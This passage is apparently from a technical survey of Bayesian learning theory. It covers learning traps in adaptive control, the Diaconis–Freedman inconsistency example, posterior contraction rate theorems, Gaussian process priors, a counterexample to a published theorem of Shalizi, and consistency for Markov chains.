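Suppose the favourable model is true and an agent with β = 0.9 initially assigns probability 0.6 to the equal-chances model. When it tries the risky option, it has a one-in-six chance of getting 0. That outcome is three times as likely under the equal-chances model, so it raises the agent's probability for that model to 0.82. The agent then chooses the safe option forever, earning 0.5 less per step on average than it would with the risky option. This follows from correct calculations, since given what the agent knew, the expected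 loss from another trial exceeded the value of the information. If the equal-chances model is true instead, the agent eventually stops experimenting with probability one and never becomes certain, but the safe option is the right choice, so its incomplete learning causes no further loss.

### Actions that teach nothing

The safe option in this example reveals nothing about the unknown. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) calls an action uninformative if it gives the same distribution of outcomes under every candidate. A belief is critical if the uninformative action is the unique best choice for immediate reward at that belief. A critical belief is a learning trap if there is a positive probability that the agent's beliefs converge to it.

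An ordinary action can teach an agent nothing. Suppose a seller thinks two demand curves are equally likely. Average sales at price p are 5 − 3p under the first and 3 − p under the second, with the same random variation around both. The expected curve is 4 − 2p, so expected revenue is highest at p = 1. But both curves give average sales of 2 at that price, so the seller can't learn which is true, however many sales it observes. If the second curve is true, a price of 1.5 would raise expected revenue from 2 to 2.25.

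This seller starts exactly at the critical belief. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that beliefs can also move into a trap from outside it. In his model the unknown has two possible values, and as the agent's belief nears the critical one, the optimal experiments become too small to move it past that point. Loertscher and McLennan found a different mechanism that also works with more than two candidates. The agent's actions become nearly uninformative as its belief approaches the critical one, so a step towards the trap slows later learning and has a more lasting effect than an equal step away. They prove that beliefs can converge to the trap when the logarithm of their distance from it falls on average at each step, and almost surely don't when it rises.

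Loertscher and McLennan prove that traps that catch an agent with a discount factor of zero persist when the discount factor is small but positive. When it is near one, choosing an action close to an uninformative one is generally a bad idea, and in McLennan's example the optimal policy jumps from one side of the uninformative action to the other. In 1991, Philippe Aghion and his co-authors extended the economists' analysis to fairly general sets of actions, still with a discounting agent.

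### The example of Keskin and Zeevi

Keskin and Zeevi's example is small enough to work through. A response depends on a control x chosen by the agent:

yₜ = θxₜ + εₜ,

where the noise εₜ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the true θ is 2.5. The agent doesn't know θ. It sets the first control to 1, and after each response it computes the least squares estimate θ̂ and sets the next control to θ̂ − 1. In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 steps, about 80% of the estimates approached 2.5. The other 20% converged to 1, and the same runs were still there after 30,000 steps.

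The value 1 is special because an estimate of 1 leads to a control of 0. The response is then pure noise, the estimate doesn't change, and the next control is 0 again. To see why runs end up there, write Jₜ for the sum of the squared controls up to step t. The least squares estimate is the sum of the products xₛyₛ divided by Jₜ. Substituting the equation for y gives

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = 2.5 + (x₁ε₁ + … + xₜεₜ)/Jₜ.

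J measures the information in the data, and there are only two possibilities for it.

- If J grows without limit, the noise term tends to zero by a law of large numbers for martingales, and the estimate converges to 2.5.
- If J stays finite, the squared controls have a finite sum, so the controls tend to 0. Each control is the estimate minus 1, so the estimate converges to 1.

Keskin and Zeevi prove that the second outcome has positive probability for every true θ other than 1. A little algebra shows how it can happen. From the second step on,

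xₜ₊₁ = xₜ × [1 + (εₜ + (2.5 − θ̂ₜ)xₜ)/Jₜ].

When xₜ is close to 0, the term that contains the truth is much smaller than the noise, and each step multiplies the control by roughly 1 + εₜ/Jₜ. This factor averages 1, but repeated multiplication by factors like this tends to shrink a number. For example, a rise of 30% followed by a fall of 30% leaves 91% of it. For noise of this size, the average logarithm of the factor is negative once J exceeds about 2. The control then shrinks roughly geometrically, and because its squares add almost nothing to J, it keeps shrinking at the same rate. If the control is large instead, J grows quickly, the factor settles near 1, and the pull towards 2.5 dominates.

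The first response is 2.5 plus noise, so the first estimate falls below 1 with probability 0.31. If the estimate is slightly below 1, the data move it up towards 2.5, but it must first pass 1, where the data run out.

Earlier cases of this kind involved limits on the controls. In 1982 Lai and Robbins disproved a conjecture of Anderson and Taylor by showing that controls based on repeated least squares can converge to the edge of the allowed range. Keskin and Zeevi's example allows any real number as a control, so the range has no edge. Keskin and Zeevi also show that prior knowledge can remove the problem. If the agent knows that θ is at least 1.5, it never sets a control below 0.5, so J grows by at least 0.25 per step and the estimate converges to the truth.

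### What the posterior shows and the estimate hides

The estimate settles down in both kinds of run, so an agent can't tell them apart from the estimate alone, but a Bayesian agent can also use the posterior variance. With a flat prior on θ, the posterior after t steps is normal, with mean equal to the least squares estimate and variance 9/Jₜ. The variance tends to zero on the runs that reach 2.5, but stays above zero on the stuck runs because J is finite. If J stops at 10, for instance, the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.95, so the true value is about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean and still quite plausible to the agent.

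With the machine, too, an agent that starts with even prior odds and gets stuck running it slowly never assigns the true pair a probability below 25%, because the likelihood ratio against that pair never exceeds 3. An agent can therefore tell when its learning is incomplete in this way and decide whether further experiments are worth running.

The remaining variance can be a weak warning because it depends on the prior. A narrow prior centered on a wrong value may leave the agent with a wrong estimate and little uncertainty about it. Later work on general agents studied an extreme case, in which the prior is so dogmatic that the agent never tries the action that would correct its beliefs.

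### Optimal experiments in a linear model

Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, proved that beliefs and actions converge when a discounting agent controls a linear process with unknown parameters. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) establishes how often the limit is wrong for an agent that chooses x from an interval and observes y = α + βx + noise. Both α and β are unknown, and the prior is a normal distribution that rules out no values. If the agent keeps choosing the same x, it learns the average response at that x but can't separate the intercept α from the slope β. Learning is complete if and only if the sum of squared differences between the agent's actions and their average grows without limit.

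A firm choosing how much to advertise can fall into this trap. Suppose the average response y is linear in advertising x and the firm earns y − x²/2, so its best action is to set x equal to the slope. Let the true intercept and slope both be 1. A firm that believes the intercept is 1.25 and the slope is 0.5 chooses x = 0.5 and expects an average response of 1.5. The true average is also 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the average response gives the firm no reason to revise its belief. Such false beliefs form a curve. Near this curve, the gap between the firm's next action and the average of its past actions is multiplied by random factors in almost the same way as the control in Keskin and Zeevi's example, and it shrinks for the same reason.

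For decision rules that respond smoothly to beliefs, Kaji and colleagues prove that the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one, at almost every parameter value that meets a regularity condition. The result requires the action to change when the estimated slope changes but the predicted outcome doesn't. A rule that always aims for the same predicted outcome violates this requirement and can often learn the truth.

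Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* that even an agent that values information ends with the wrong slope. This happens with probability one under the optimal policy, for every discount factor below one and almost every regular parameter value. Once the agent's beliefs are precise, a small departure from the action that looks best lowers the expected payoff in proportion to the square of the departure, and the information it yields is worth a similarly small amount. With a fixed discount factor, that value eventually becomes too low to justify varying actions as much as learning requires. In McLennan's example a patient agent could skip a single uninformative action, but here repeating any action leaves the slope undetermined.

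They also simulated a firm that looks 28 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.6. The true slope was 1. After 1,000 steps, the median estimate was 0.53 when the prior for the slope had mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and 1.36 when the prior had mean 1.5.

In the advertising problem, the agent can work out before its first action that its optimal policy will almost surely leave it with a wrong estimate of the slope. This result depends on the agent discounting future rewards. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can keep experimenting at a decreasing frequency and learn both parameters without lowering that average.

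### When the unknown randomness doesn't depend on the agent

The difficulty disappears if the agent's actions don't affect which data it sees. *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* studies this case using a shop that orders stock without knowing the distribution of demand, which varies with an observable context such as the season. The context follows a Markov chain with known transition probabilities. Orders don't affect demand, which the shop observes directly, and their effect on the stock is known.

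The expected evidence against a wrong candidate is then the average of its KL divergences in each context, weighted by the contexts' long-run frequencies. This has the same form as the policy-weighted divergence, except that the agent can't change the weights. The theorem assumes that the chain can reach every context from every other, so all the weights are positive, and evidence accumulates at a steady rate against a candidate that is wrong in any context. The other conditions are mild. The parameter set is compact and convex, the prior density is bounded above and away from zero, and the likelihoods are positive, continuous in the parameter and not too extreme. The posterior probability of parameters that fit worse than the best one by any fixed amount then falls exponentially with the number of observations. If the model is well specified and identifiable, the posterior concentrates on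 the truth.

The machine can be made to fit this pattern. Suppose a random shock hits it at each step, and the agent can measure every shock. The machine breaks if the shock exceeds a known threshold, which is lower at fast speed. An agent that always runs the machine slowly then also learns the risk of running it fast, by counting the shocks that would have broken it at fast speed. It can collect the 164 observations needed to tell a fast-speed risk of 0.30 from 0.20 without ever running the machine fast.

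An agent's choices can limit what it learns by limiting what it can measure. In a variant of Keskin and Zeevi's example, θ rises and falls between 2.5 and 4.5 regardless of what the agent does, and 20% of the runs still converge to 1. The agent can observe θ only through its effect on the response, and a control of 0 hides that effect. Similarly, when a shop that records sales instead of demand sells out, it learns only that demand was at least as large as its stock. If it orders too little, it may never find out how much it could have sold.

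## 1986 to 2008: from consistency to contraction rates

While economists studied agents whose data stop being informative, statisticians found that a Bayesian can go wrong even with unlimited informative data, if the set of candidate models is large enough. Freedman had given examples of this in the 1960s, but they hadn't worried many Bayesians. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) report in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that the usual reaction was "nobody would ever use a prior like that", so they examined a kind of prior that a Bayesian statistician had proposed for practical work.

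### A sensor with an unknown offset

Suppose a robot's position sensor has a constant offset θ, so each reading of a known position is off by θ plus a random error. The agent knows only that the errors are symmetric about zero. In 1979 Dalal suggested a Dirichlet process prior for the error distribution in such problems, adjusted so that every draw is symmetric. Diaconis and Freedman centred the process on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and gave θ a standard normal prior.

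The average and the median of the readings both converge to the true offset, but the Bayesian estimate, the posterior mean, does not always do so. Diaconis and Freedman proved that for some smooth error distributions with three peaks, the tallest at zero, the estimate never converges. If the true offset is 0, the estimate after many readings is close to some nonzero number γ about half the time and close to −γ the other half.

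The trouble comes from the discreteness of the Dirichlet process. Under a symmetric discrete distribution, two errors are likely to match, one being x and the other −x. But two readings can match this way only if the offset lies exactly halfway between them. At any other offset, all the errors are new values, which the process models as independent draws from its Cauchy centre. For the error distributions in question, these other offsets dominate the posterior, so the agent behaves as if it knew that the errors were Cauchy.

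A simplified case shows how badly that can turn out. Suppose nearly all errors are close to 2 or −2, equally often. The Cauchy density at distance x from the centre is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), so at the true offset each reading contributes a factor of about 1/5 to the likelihood. At an offset of √3 ≈ 1.73, half the readings are about 0.27 away and half are about 3.73 away, and the geometric mean of their factors is about 1/4. The log-likelihood of this wrong offset therefore grows by about 0.22 nats per reading relative to the true one, and after 100 readings the likelihood ratio in its favour is about five billion. The offset −√3 fits equally well on average, but two more readings near 2 than near −2 are enough to favour √3 by 194 to 1. The agent is nearly always sure of one of the two wrong values, and it switches between them as the readings come in.

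### The argument over the example

The *Annals of Statistics* printed the paper with comments from other statisticians. In his notes *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures*, Cosma Shalizi says the exchange is worth reading if only for the "academic snark" in the authors' reply.

One objection was that the three-peaked density isn't in the support of a prior that produces only discrete distributions. Diaconis and Freedman answered that the prior does give positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of that density. They also noted that the prior gives every single distribution probability zero, so a critic can always find, after the fact, some feature that distinguishes the troublesome one. Schwartz's condition explains the failure better. Every distribution the prior produces is discrete and the truth is continuous, so every KL divergence is infinite and the truth isn't in the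 KL support. The posterior can sometimes be consistent even so. Kleijn's lecture slides *Bayesian Statistics* (2016) point out that if the agent could observe the errors directly, the Dirichlet process would give a weakly consistent posterior as long as its centre covered the range of the true errors. The failure comes from combining the Dirichlet process with an unknown offset.

Some Bayesians regard probabilities purely as degrees of belief and don't think there is a true model to converge to. Diaconis and Freedman gave them two reasons to care about consistency. They proved, under continuity conditions, that a prior is consistent exactly when a Bayesian with any other prior is sure that their predictions will eventually agree. They also suggested testing a prior on imaginary data. Someone who generates readings from the three-peaked density and sees the posterior jump back and forth will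 probably want a different prior.

They agreed that a statistician who really has a sharp prior should use it, whatever happens on a set of prior probability zero. But they opposed choosing a prior for mathematical convenience in a problem with many unknowns, where "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

Their later work on regression shows that a seemingly small change in the prior can determine whether estimates are consistent. In Diaconis and Freedman (1998), *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, the agent predicts a number from a long list of yes-or-no features, and its prior assumes that only the first k features matter, for an unknown k. The estimates are consistent for every true function if the prior over functions of those k features is normal, but "inconsistency is the rule" if it is flat.

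### Sieves and summability

The Hellinger version of Schwartz's theorem doesn't cover models that allow arbitrarily rough densities. Andrew Barron found a way to cover them, which he published with Schervish and Wasserman in 1999. The agent can ignore the rough densities if its prior makes them improbable enough.

The posterior is consistent in Hellinger distance if the KL support condition holds and, for each sample size n, the model has a subset, called a sieve, that meets two conditions. The sieve's metric entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it, must grow no faster than a small multiple of n. The prior probability outside the sieve must be at most exp(−bn) for some b > 0.

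The sieve is covered by few enough balls that the truth can be tested against each one. Models outside the sieve need no tests. When the truth generates the data, the likelihood ratio of any candidate to the truth has expectation at most 1, so these models contribute at most their prior probability, exp(−bn), to the expected numerator of Bayes' formula. Schwartz's lower bound on the denominator, exp(−cn), holds for every c > 0 once n is large enough, so choosing c < b shows that their posterior probability tends to zero.

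For the robot whose slip on each step is between 0 and 1 metre, let the candidate densities be histograms with any number m of equal bins. The prior gives m bins probability 2⁻ᵐ and is uniform over the heights. The number of balls needed to cover the m-bin histograms grows exponentially in m. The sieve of histograms with at most δn bins therefore satisfies both conditions, since its entropy is proportional to δn, which is within the bound for small δ, and the prior probability outside it is about 2^(−δn). The density that alternates between 2 and 0 on successive millimetres has 1,000 bins, and histograms with at least 1,000 bins have a total prior probability of 2⁻⁹⁹⁹.

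Stephen Walker's 2004 theorem does not need a sieve. It assumes KL support and that countably many Hellinger balls cover the model, with the square roots of their prior probabilities having a finite sum. The histogram prior fails the second condition when the balls are small, because the number of balls needed to cover the histograms with m bins grows faster than 2ᵐ. Giving m bins a probability proportional to 1/m! would satisfy it. Kleijn and Zhao point out that Schwartz's theorem only requires enough prior mass near the truth, whereas Walker's also limits the mass farther away, so the two theorems seem to differ in substance.

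### The general rate theorem

Proving a contraction rate requires repeating such arguments with a distance that shrinks as data accumulate. Shen and Wasserman did this independently of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, whose theorem in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* became the standard one.

Let εₙ be a sequence that tends to zero slowly enough that nεₙ² tends to infinity, and let C be a positive constant. As before, K(p₀, p) is the KL divergence of p from the truth. Write V(p₀, p) for the average of the squared log-likelihood ratio under the truth. The theorem has three conditions:

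- Prior mass: the candidates with K(p₀, p) ≤ εₙ² and V(p₀, p) ≤ εₙ² have prior probability at least exp(−Cnεₙ²).
- Complexity: the sieve contains at most exp(nεₙ²) models that are all at least εₙ apart in Hellinger distance.
- Remainder: the prior probability outside the sieve is at most exp(−(C + 4)nεₙ²).

Then, for a large enough constant M, the posterior probability of the models farther than Mεₙ from the truth tends to zero in probability.

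The proof has the same outline as Schwartz's, but now every term is a power of exp(nεₙ²).

*The complexity condition guarantees that suitable tests exist.* Le Cam and Birgé had shown that the truth can be tested against a whole Hellinger ball of radius r/2, centred at distance r from the truth, with both error probabilities at most exp(−knr²) for a fixed constant k. At most exp(nεₙ²) such balls cover the part of the sieve beyond distance Mεₙ from the truth, and the combined test rejects the truth if any of the individual tests does. The chance of wrongly rejecting the truth is then at most about exp(nεₙ²) × exp(−kM²nεₙ²), which vanishes if M is large.

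After testing, the distant models inside the sieve contribute at most exp(−kM²nεₙ²) to the expected value of the numerator. The models outside the sieve contribute at most their prior probability, which the remainder condition bounds by exp(−(C + 4)nεₙ²). For large M the total is at most 2·exp(−(C + 4)nεₙ²).

*The prior-mass condition bounds the denominator.* Schwartz could apply the law of large numbers to a fixed neighbourhood. Here the neighbourhood shrinks as n grows, so the proof has to control the random fluctuations at each n, which is why the condition includes V. Chebyshev's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − 1/(nεₙ²), the denominator is at least exp(−2nεₙ²) times the prior mass near the truth, and so at least exp(−(C + 2)nεₙ²).

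The ratio is at most 2·exp(−2nεₙ²), which tends to zero.

The complexity condition limits how small εₙ can be. If exp(nεₙ²) balls of radius εₙ cover the model and the prior gives them about equal mass, each has probability roughly exp(−nεₙ²), as the prior-mass condition requires. So a prior gives a good contraction rate if it spreads its mass evenly at the scale the data can resolve.

No posterior can contract faster, across all the truths in a model, than the best estimator converges. If the posterior contracts at rate εₙ, the ball of radius εₙ with the highest posterior probability must overlap the ball of the same radius around the truth, because both hold nearly all the probability. The centre of the first ball is therefore an estimate within 2εₙ of the truth.

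The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn and Zhao describe waiting times on the integers from 2 upwards, with probabilities proportional to 1/(kᵃ(ln k)³). The tails are so heavy that V is infinite between the case a = 1 and every larger a. No prior can then satisfy the prior-mass condition. Kleijn and Zhao prove a version of the theorem that drops V and instead requires an integrability condition on the likelihood ratios. This version gives the usual parametric rate in their example. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) extended the theorem to dependent data, including Markov processes.

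### Finitely many parameters

The chance that a slow-running machine breaks is a single number, and a uniform prior gives the values within ε of the truth a probability of about 2ε. The prior-mass condition therefore requires 2ε to be at least roughly exp(−Cnε²), which holds only if ε is at least of order √(ln n/n). The logarithm is a by-product of the method, and a refined theorem in the same paper removes it by treating the models around the truth one shell at a time. In a model with m parameters, the number of balls needed to cover the shell between distances ε and 2ε doesn't depend on ε, whereas the number needed to cover the whole model is of order ε⁻ᵐ. The resulting rate is n^(−1/2), so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data.

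For such models the limiting shape of the posterior is also known. Laplace found it in 1774, and the result is now called the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Le Cam's version, as stated in Kleijn's slides, requires the model to be smooth at the true parameter with an invertible Fisher information matrix I, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves there. The prior must also have positive density around the true parameter, and the posterior must contract at rate n^(−1/2). The total variation distance between the posterior and a normal distribution then tends to zero. This normal distribution is centred on an efficient estimate, such as the maximum likelihood estimate, and has covariance I⁻¹/n.

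The Fisher information about a breakage chance of 0.10 is 1/(0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 11 per visit. The posterior is roughly normal, with standard deviation 0.027 after 125 slow steps and 0.0027 after 12,500. The details of the prior no longer matter. An interval with 95% posterior probability also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments, so Bayesian and classical error bars agree.

When an agent chooses its speed, n must be counted separately for each speed. The agent that ran fast 20 times in a million working steps estimates the slow risk to within about 0.0003, but the fast risk of 0.30 only to within about 0.10. If it never runs fast, the Fisher information about the fast risk is zero, so the information matrix isn't invertible and the theorem doesn't apply.

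The theorem can still hold when the model contains an unknown function as well as the parameter of interest. Kleijn's slides include a result by Chae, Kim and Kleijn on the sensor problem, in which the candidate error distributions are symmetric mixtures of normal distributions instead of draws from a bare Dirichlet process. The posterior for the offset is then asymptotically normal, with the smallest variance an efficient estimator can achieve. Their result assumes that the true errors follow such a mixture, which rules out the bounded distributions in Diaconis and Freedman's example.

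### Learning a smooth function

Often the unknown is a whole function, such as a density or the expected slip at each speed. Say that a function of d variables has smoothness β if, roughly speaking, it has β bounded derivatives. To describe it to within ε, one can divide its domain into cells of side ε^(1/β) and record a few numbers in each. That takes about ε^(−d/β) numbers, and the metric entropy is of the same order. Setting it equal to nε² gives

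εₙ = n^(−β/(2β + d)).

For β = 2 and d = 1 the exponent is 2/5, so reducing the error tenfold takes 10^2.5 ≈ 316 times as much data. For d = 10 the exponent is 1/7, and the same reduction takes ten million times as much data.

Even a small dynamics model can involve ten variables. If a robot's state has four coordinates and its action has two, the density of the next state depends on 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 variables. Learning only the average next state involves six variables, for which the factor is 100,000.

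Rates like these look too pessimistic for modern image generators. In *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, Goyal and Póczos (2026) use an estimate that the ImageNet photographs vary along only about 19 dimensions. With β = 2 the rate is n^(−2/23), so a tenfold improvement would take more than 10¹¹ times as much data. In practice the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality, improves roughly like n^(−0.54). It measures something different from the distances in the theory, but the gap is very wide. Goyal and Póczos suggest that smoothness classes contain many distributions that never occur in practice. They study priors that concentrate on well-separated clusters, where a number k measures the degree of concentration. Using the theorem of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, they prove that if likelihood ratios are bounded, the average error is about √(k/n)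 up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the number of variables.

They average over true distributions drawn from the prior and assume the learner knows that prior. Like Doob's theorem, the result gives no guarantee for a particular true distribution that the prior neglects.

### Gaussian processes and the wrong smoothness

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. It is a common prior for unknown functions. The modeller chooses the typical smoothness α of its draws, which may differ from the smoothness β of the true function.

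In 2008 Aad van der Vaart and Harry van Zanten reduced the conditions of the general theorem to a single inequality for Gaussian process priors. The prior probability of functions within ε of the truth is roughly exp(−φ(ε)), where φ(ε) is the sum of two terms. The first is minus the logarithm of the probability that a draw stays within ε of zero. The second is a penalty for shifting the process so that it is centred within ε of the true function, and it is large if that function is rougher than typical draws. Because a suitable sieve always exists, the posterior contracts at rate εₙ if φ(εₙ) ≤ nεₙ². For standard processes the rate is n^(−min(α, β)/(2α + d)), where α is the smoothness of the prior, β is the smoothness of the true function and d is the input dimension. This rate is the best possible when α = β.

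The effect of a mismatch is easiest to see for d = 1. Suppose the function is a sum of waves with frequencies k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and n observations reveal each wave's coefficient with noise of variance 1/n. Under the prior, coefficient k is normal with mean zero and variance k^(−(2α+1)). The posterior mean is then the observed coefficient multiplied by n/(n + k^(2α+1)). This multiplier is close to 1 for frequencies well below the cut-off F = n^(1/(2α+1)) and close to 0 for frequencies well above it. So the agent learns roughly F coefficients and largely ignores the rest. Noise in the learned coefficients adds about F/n to the squared error, and ignoring the rest adds at most about F^(−2β).

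If the true smoothness is 2, three choices of prior compare as follows.

| Smoothness of the prior | Error | Posterior's own spread | Data needed for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Brownian motion) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| 2 | n^(−2/5) | n^(−2/5) | 316 times |
| 5 | n^(−2/11) | n^(−5/11) | about 316,000 times |

An agent with the rough prior fits too much noise. With the overly smooth prior, it discards real detail, and its uncertainty shrinks much faster than its error, as the table shows. After a million observations, the error can be roughly 40 times the spread. The posterior is consistent, but its error bars are too narrow to be useful, so the agreement between Bayesian and classical intervals doesn't carry over to unknown functions. An agent that uses the posterior's spread to decide where it needs more data would stop exploring too early.

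The modeller rarely knows β. Van der Vaart and van Zanten showed in 2009 that putting a suitable prior on the process's length scale as well makes the posterior contract at the best rate whatever the value of β, up to a logarithmic factor.

### A published rate theorem that fails

Theorem 6 of Shalizi's widely cited *Dynamics of Bayesian updating with dependent data and misspecified models* (2009) states contraction rates under very general conditions. Mildner's *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite—Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) gives a counterexample to that theorem that uses only a fair coin.

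The candidates are chances of heads θ between 1/4 and 3/4. The prior density is proportional to exp(−|θ − 1/2|⁻ᵐ) for some m > 2, so it is positive everywhere except at 1/2 but extremely small nearby. Mildner checks that all of Shalizi's assumptions hold. Theorem 6 then implies that after t flips almost all the posterior probability is on candidates whose KL divergence from the truth is at most t^(−2/m). Mildner proves that their posterior probability tends to zero instead.

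For m = 4 and t = 10⁶ flips, the theorem puts θ within about 0.022 of 1/2. But the prior probability of that interval is around exp(−4t), which is too small for the data to overcome. A value of θ at distance r from 1/2 loses about r⁻⁴ nats of log posterior weight from its low prior density and about 2r²t nats from its worse fit. The total loss is smallest at r = t^(−1/6) = 0.1. So after a million flips of a fair coin, the agent is nearly certain that the chance of heads is close to 0.4 or close to 0.6. The posterior is still consistent, because every neighbourhood of 1/2 has positive prior probability, but it contracts at t^(−1/6) instead of the usual t^(−1/2). The prior-mass condition of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart gives the correct rate here, and Theorem 6 has no such condition.

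Mildner traces the error to a step in Shalizi's proof that needs a small constant η to stay below the shrinking radius, which eventually falls below any fixed η. For each fixed η, the bound holds from some time onwards, but that time is random and depends on η.

Theorem 1 of Shalizi's paper holds after a small change to its proof. Mildner finds the proofs of Theorems 2 to 5 invalid as well and suspects that their assumptions are too weak. For Theorem 3, on consistency, Mildner can replace the bound on the denominator but not the one on the numerator. Theorem 5 has a counterexample too, though Mildner sketches a repair that averages the relevant divergences over time and assumes that the posterior mass on inferior models vanishes. Mildner's new theorems on consistency and contraction rates use different assumptions and apply to dependent data and to models that don't contain the truth.

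## 2006 onwards: Markov chains, diffusions and hidden states

Mildner's counterexample uses independent coin flips, but Shalizi wrote the failed theorem for dependent data, which is also what dynamics models learn from. Whether a machine works at the next step depends on whether it works now, so an observer sees one long trajectory instead of many separate draws. If nobody chooses any actions and the machine always runs slow, its condition follows a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Extending the classical theorems to such data required new tests and a new way to control the random fluctuations of the likelihood.

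### How far apart are two transition models?

Schwartz had expected her theorem to extend to Markov processes. Tang (2003) extended it in *Dirichlet Process Mixture Models For Markov Processes* by constructing tests with exponentially small errors. Ghosal and Tang published a more general theorem in 2006. *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* describes that theorem as "slick" but its conditions as ugly to verify.

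Part of the difficulty is choosing a distance. A transition model gives a separate next-state distribution for every current state, so two models have a separate Hellinger distance at each state. Antoniano-Villalobos and Walker, in *Bayesian Consistency for Markov Models*, show what can go wrong with a linear autoregression, in which the next state is normal with mean θx and standard deviation 1 when the current state is x. With the squared Hellinger distance rescaled to have a maximum of 1, two slopes θ₁ and θ₂ differ at x by

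1 − exp(−x²(θ₁ − θ₂)²/8).

For slopes that differ by 0.5, this is 0.03 at x = 1 and 0.96 at x = 10. One version of Ghosal and Tang's theorem takes the largest distance over all states and requires the model to be compact, so that finitely many balls of any radius cover it. Here the largest distance between two different slopes is 1, however close they are, so this version applies only to models with finitely many slopes. Another version drops compactness but takes the smallest distance over all states. Every slope predicts the same next state at x = 0, so the smallest distance is zero, and consistency in that sense does not imply that the posterior concentrates near the true slope.

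Antoniano-Villalobos and Walker compare the models' joint predictions for the next two states. From x = 0 the next state carries no information about the slope, but it is almost surely nonzero, so the state after it does. The squared two-step distance is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1 − 2/√(4 + (θ₁ − θ₂)²), or about 0.03 for slopes that differ by 0.5. The expected square root of the likelihood ratio for a slope that is wrong by 0.5 therefore falls by at least about 3% every two steps, wherever the chain is. Their proof follows Walker's 2004 theorem and needs no tests. The prior must meet a summability condition like Walker's, and the true model must be in the prior's KL support, with the KL divergence averaged over the states the chain visits in the long run.

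This gives consistency without a rate. In *Bayesian consistency for a nonparametric stationary Markov model*, Chae and Walker (2019) later proved consistency for models built from mixtures. When the true dynamics are outside the mixture family, their result uses an average distance between the predictions.

### The evidence in a trajectory

Ghosal and van der Vaart proved contraction rates in their 2007 paper. They assume that the chain is stationary: it starts from its long-run distribution Q, so it has the same chance of being in each state at every step. Write p₀ for the true transition model and p for a rival. Every transition then contributes the same amount to the expected log-likelihood ratio, so the KL divergence of the whole trajectory is

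n × (average over x drawn from Q of K(p₀(·|x), p(·|x))) + K(q₀, q),

where q₀ and q are the long-run distributions under the two models. The last term comes from the first state and doesn't grow with n.

The average in the first term is the policy-weighted KL divergence of a fixed policy. For the machine that always runs slow, it is again 0.031 nats per step against a rival model with a breakage chance of 0.20, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 150 steps, 125 of them working steps. The first state adds only 0.039 nats, about as much as one working step, because the machine works 5/6 of the time and would work 5/7 of the time under the rival.

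### Tests for a chain

Lucien Birgé had constructed suitable tests for Markov chains. They require every candidate model to move around the state space in a roughly similar way. Precisely, there must be numbers k and l and a finite measure ν, which assigns a weight to each set of states, such that for every candidate, every starting state x and every set A,

P(X_l ∈ A | X₀ = x) ≤ c₁ ν(A) and ν(A) ≤ c₂ × (1/k) × [P(X₁ ∈ A | X₀ = x) + … + P(X_k ∈ A | X₀ = x)],

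with constants c₁ and c₂ that don't depend on the candidate, x or A. The lower bound on the probabilities guarantees that the chain soon visits every set that ν counts, wherever it starts. The upper bound prevents it from spending much time in places that ν neglects.

For the machine, let ν give weight 1/2 to each state. The upper bound is then trivial. The lower bound fails if the candidates include a breakage chance of zero, because that machine never visits the broken state, but it holds if the prior is restricted to chances above, say, 0.01. The theorem needs this restriction, although the posterior converges without it because each working step is an independent trial. The theorem also excludes the linear autoregression, which is a more serious limitation. The further out the state starts, the further out it is likely to be l steps later, so no finite measure can dominate all these distributions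 at once.

The distance between two models is the square root of the average, over states with weights ν, of their squared Hellinger distance. For a rival model at distance d from the truth, Birgé's tests distinguish the truth from all models within d/8 of the rival, with both error probabilities at most exp(−Knd²). The constant K depends on k and l but not on n, so after n steps the tests are as powerful, up to a constant, as they would be for n independent observations.

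### What slow mixing costs

Bounding the denominator of Bayes' formula requires a bound on how much the log-likelihood ratio fluctuates around its average. With dependent data, one unusual stretch of the trajectory can affect many terms of the ratio. Ghosal and van der Vaart control this with mixing coefficients. The coefficient αₕ compares the probability that an event A happens now and an event B happens h steps later with the product of their separate probabilities, and equals the largest difference over all A and B. For the machine, αₕ is (5/36) × 0.4ʰ. After five steps it is 0.0014, so the machine's condition is almost independent of its earlier condition. If the coefficients fall fast enough that a certain power of them has a finite sum, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio grows in proportion to n, as it does for independent data.

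The size of that sum matters too. Suppose a robot moves between a carpeted room and a tiled one, and we want to learn how often it slips on tile. If it changes rooms with probability 1/2 at each step, a run of 1,000 steps includes about 500 on tile, give or take 16. If it changes rooms with probability 1/1,000, it still spends half its time on tile in the long run, and the expected evidence is the same. But in 37% of runs it never changes rooms, and half of those runs are entirely on carpet, so about 18% of runs give no information about slipping on tile. Even over a million steps, the relative fluctuation in the number of tile steps is about 32 times as large as for the first robot.

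In this example, slow mixing multiplies the amount of data needed by a constant but does not change the exponent of the contraction rate. If the sum of the coefficients is infinite, Ghosal and van der Vaart's theorem gives no rate.

### The rate theorem for chains

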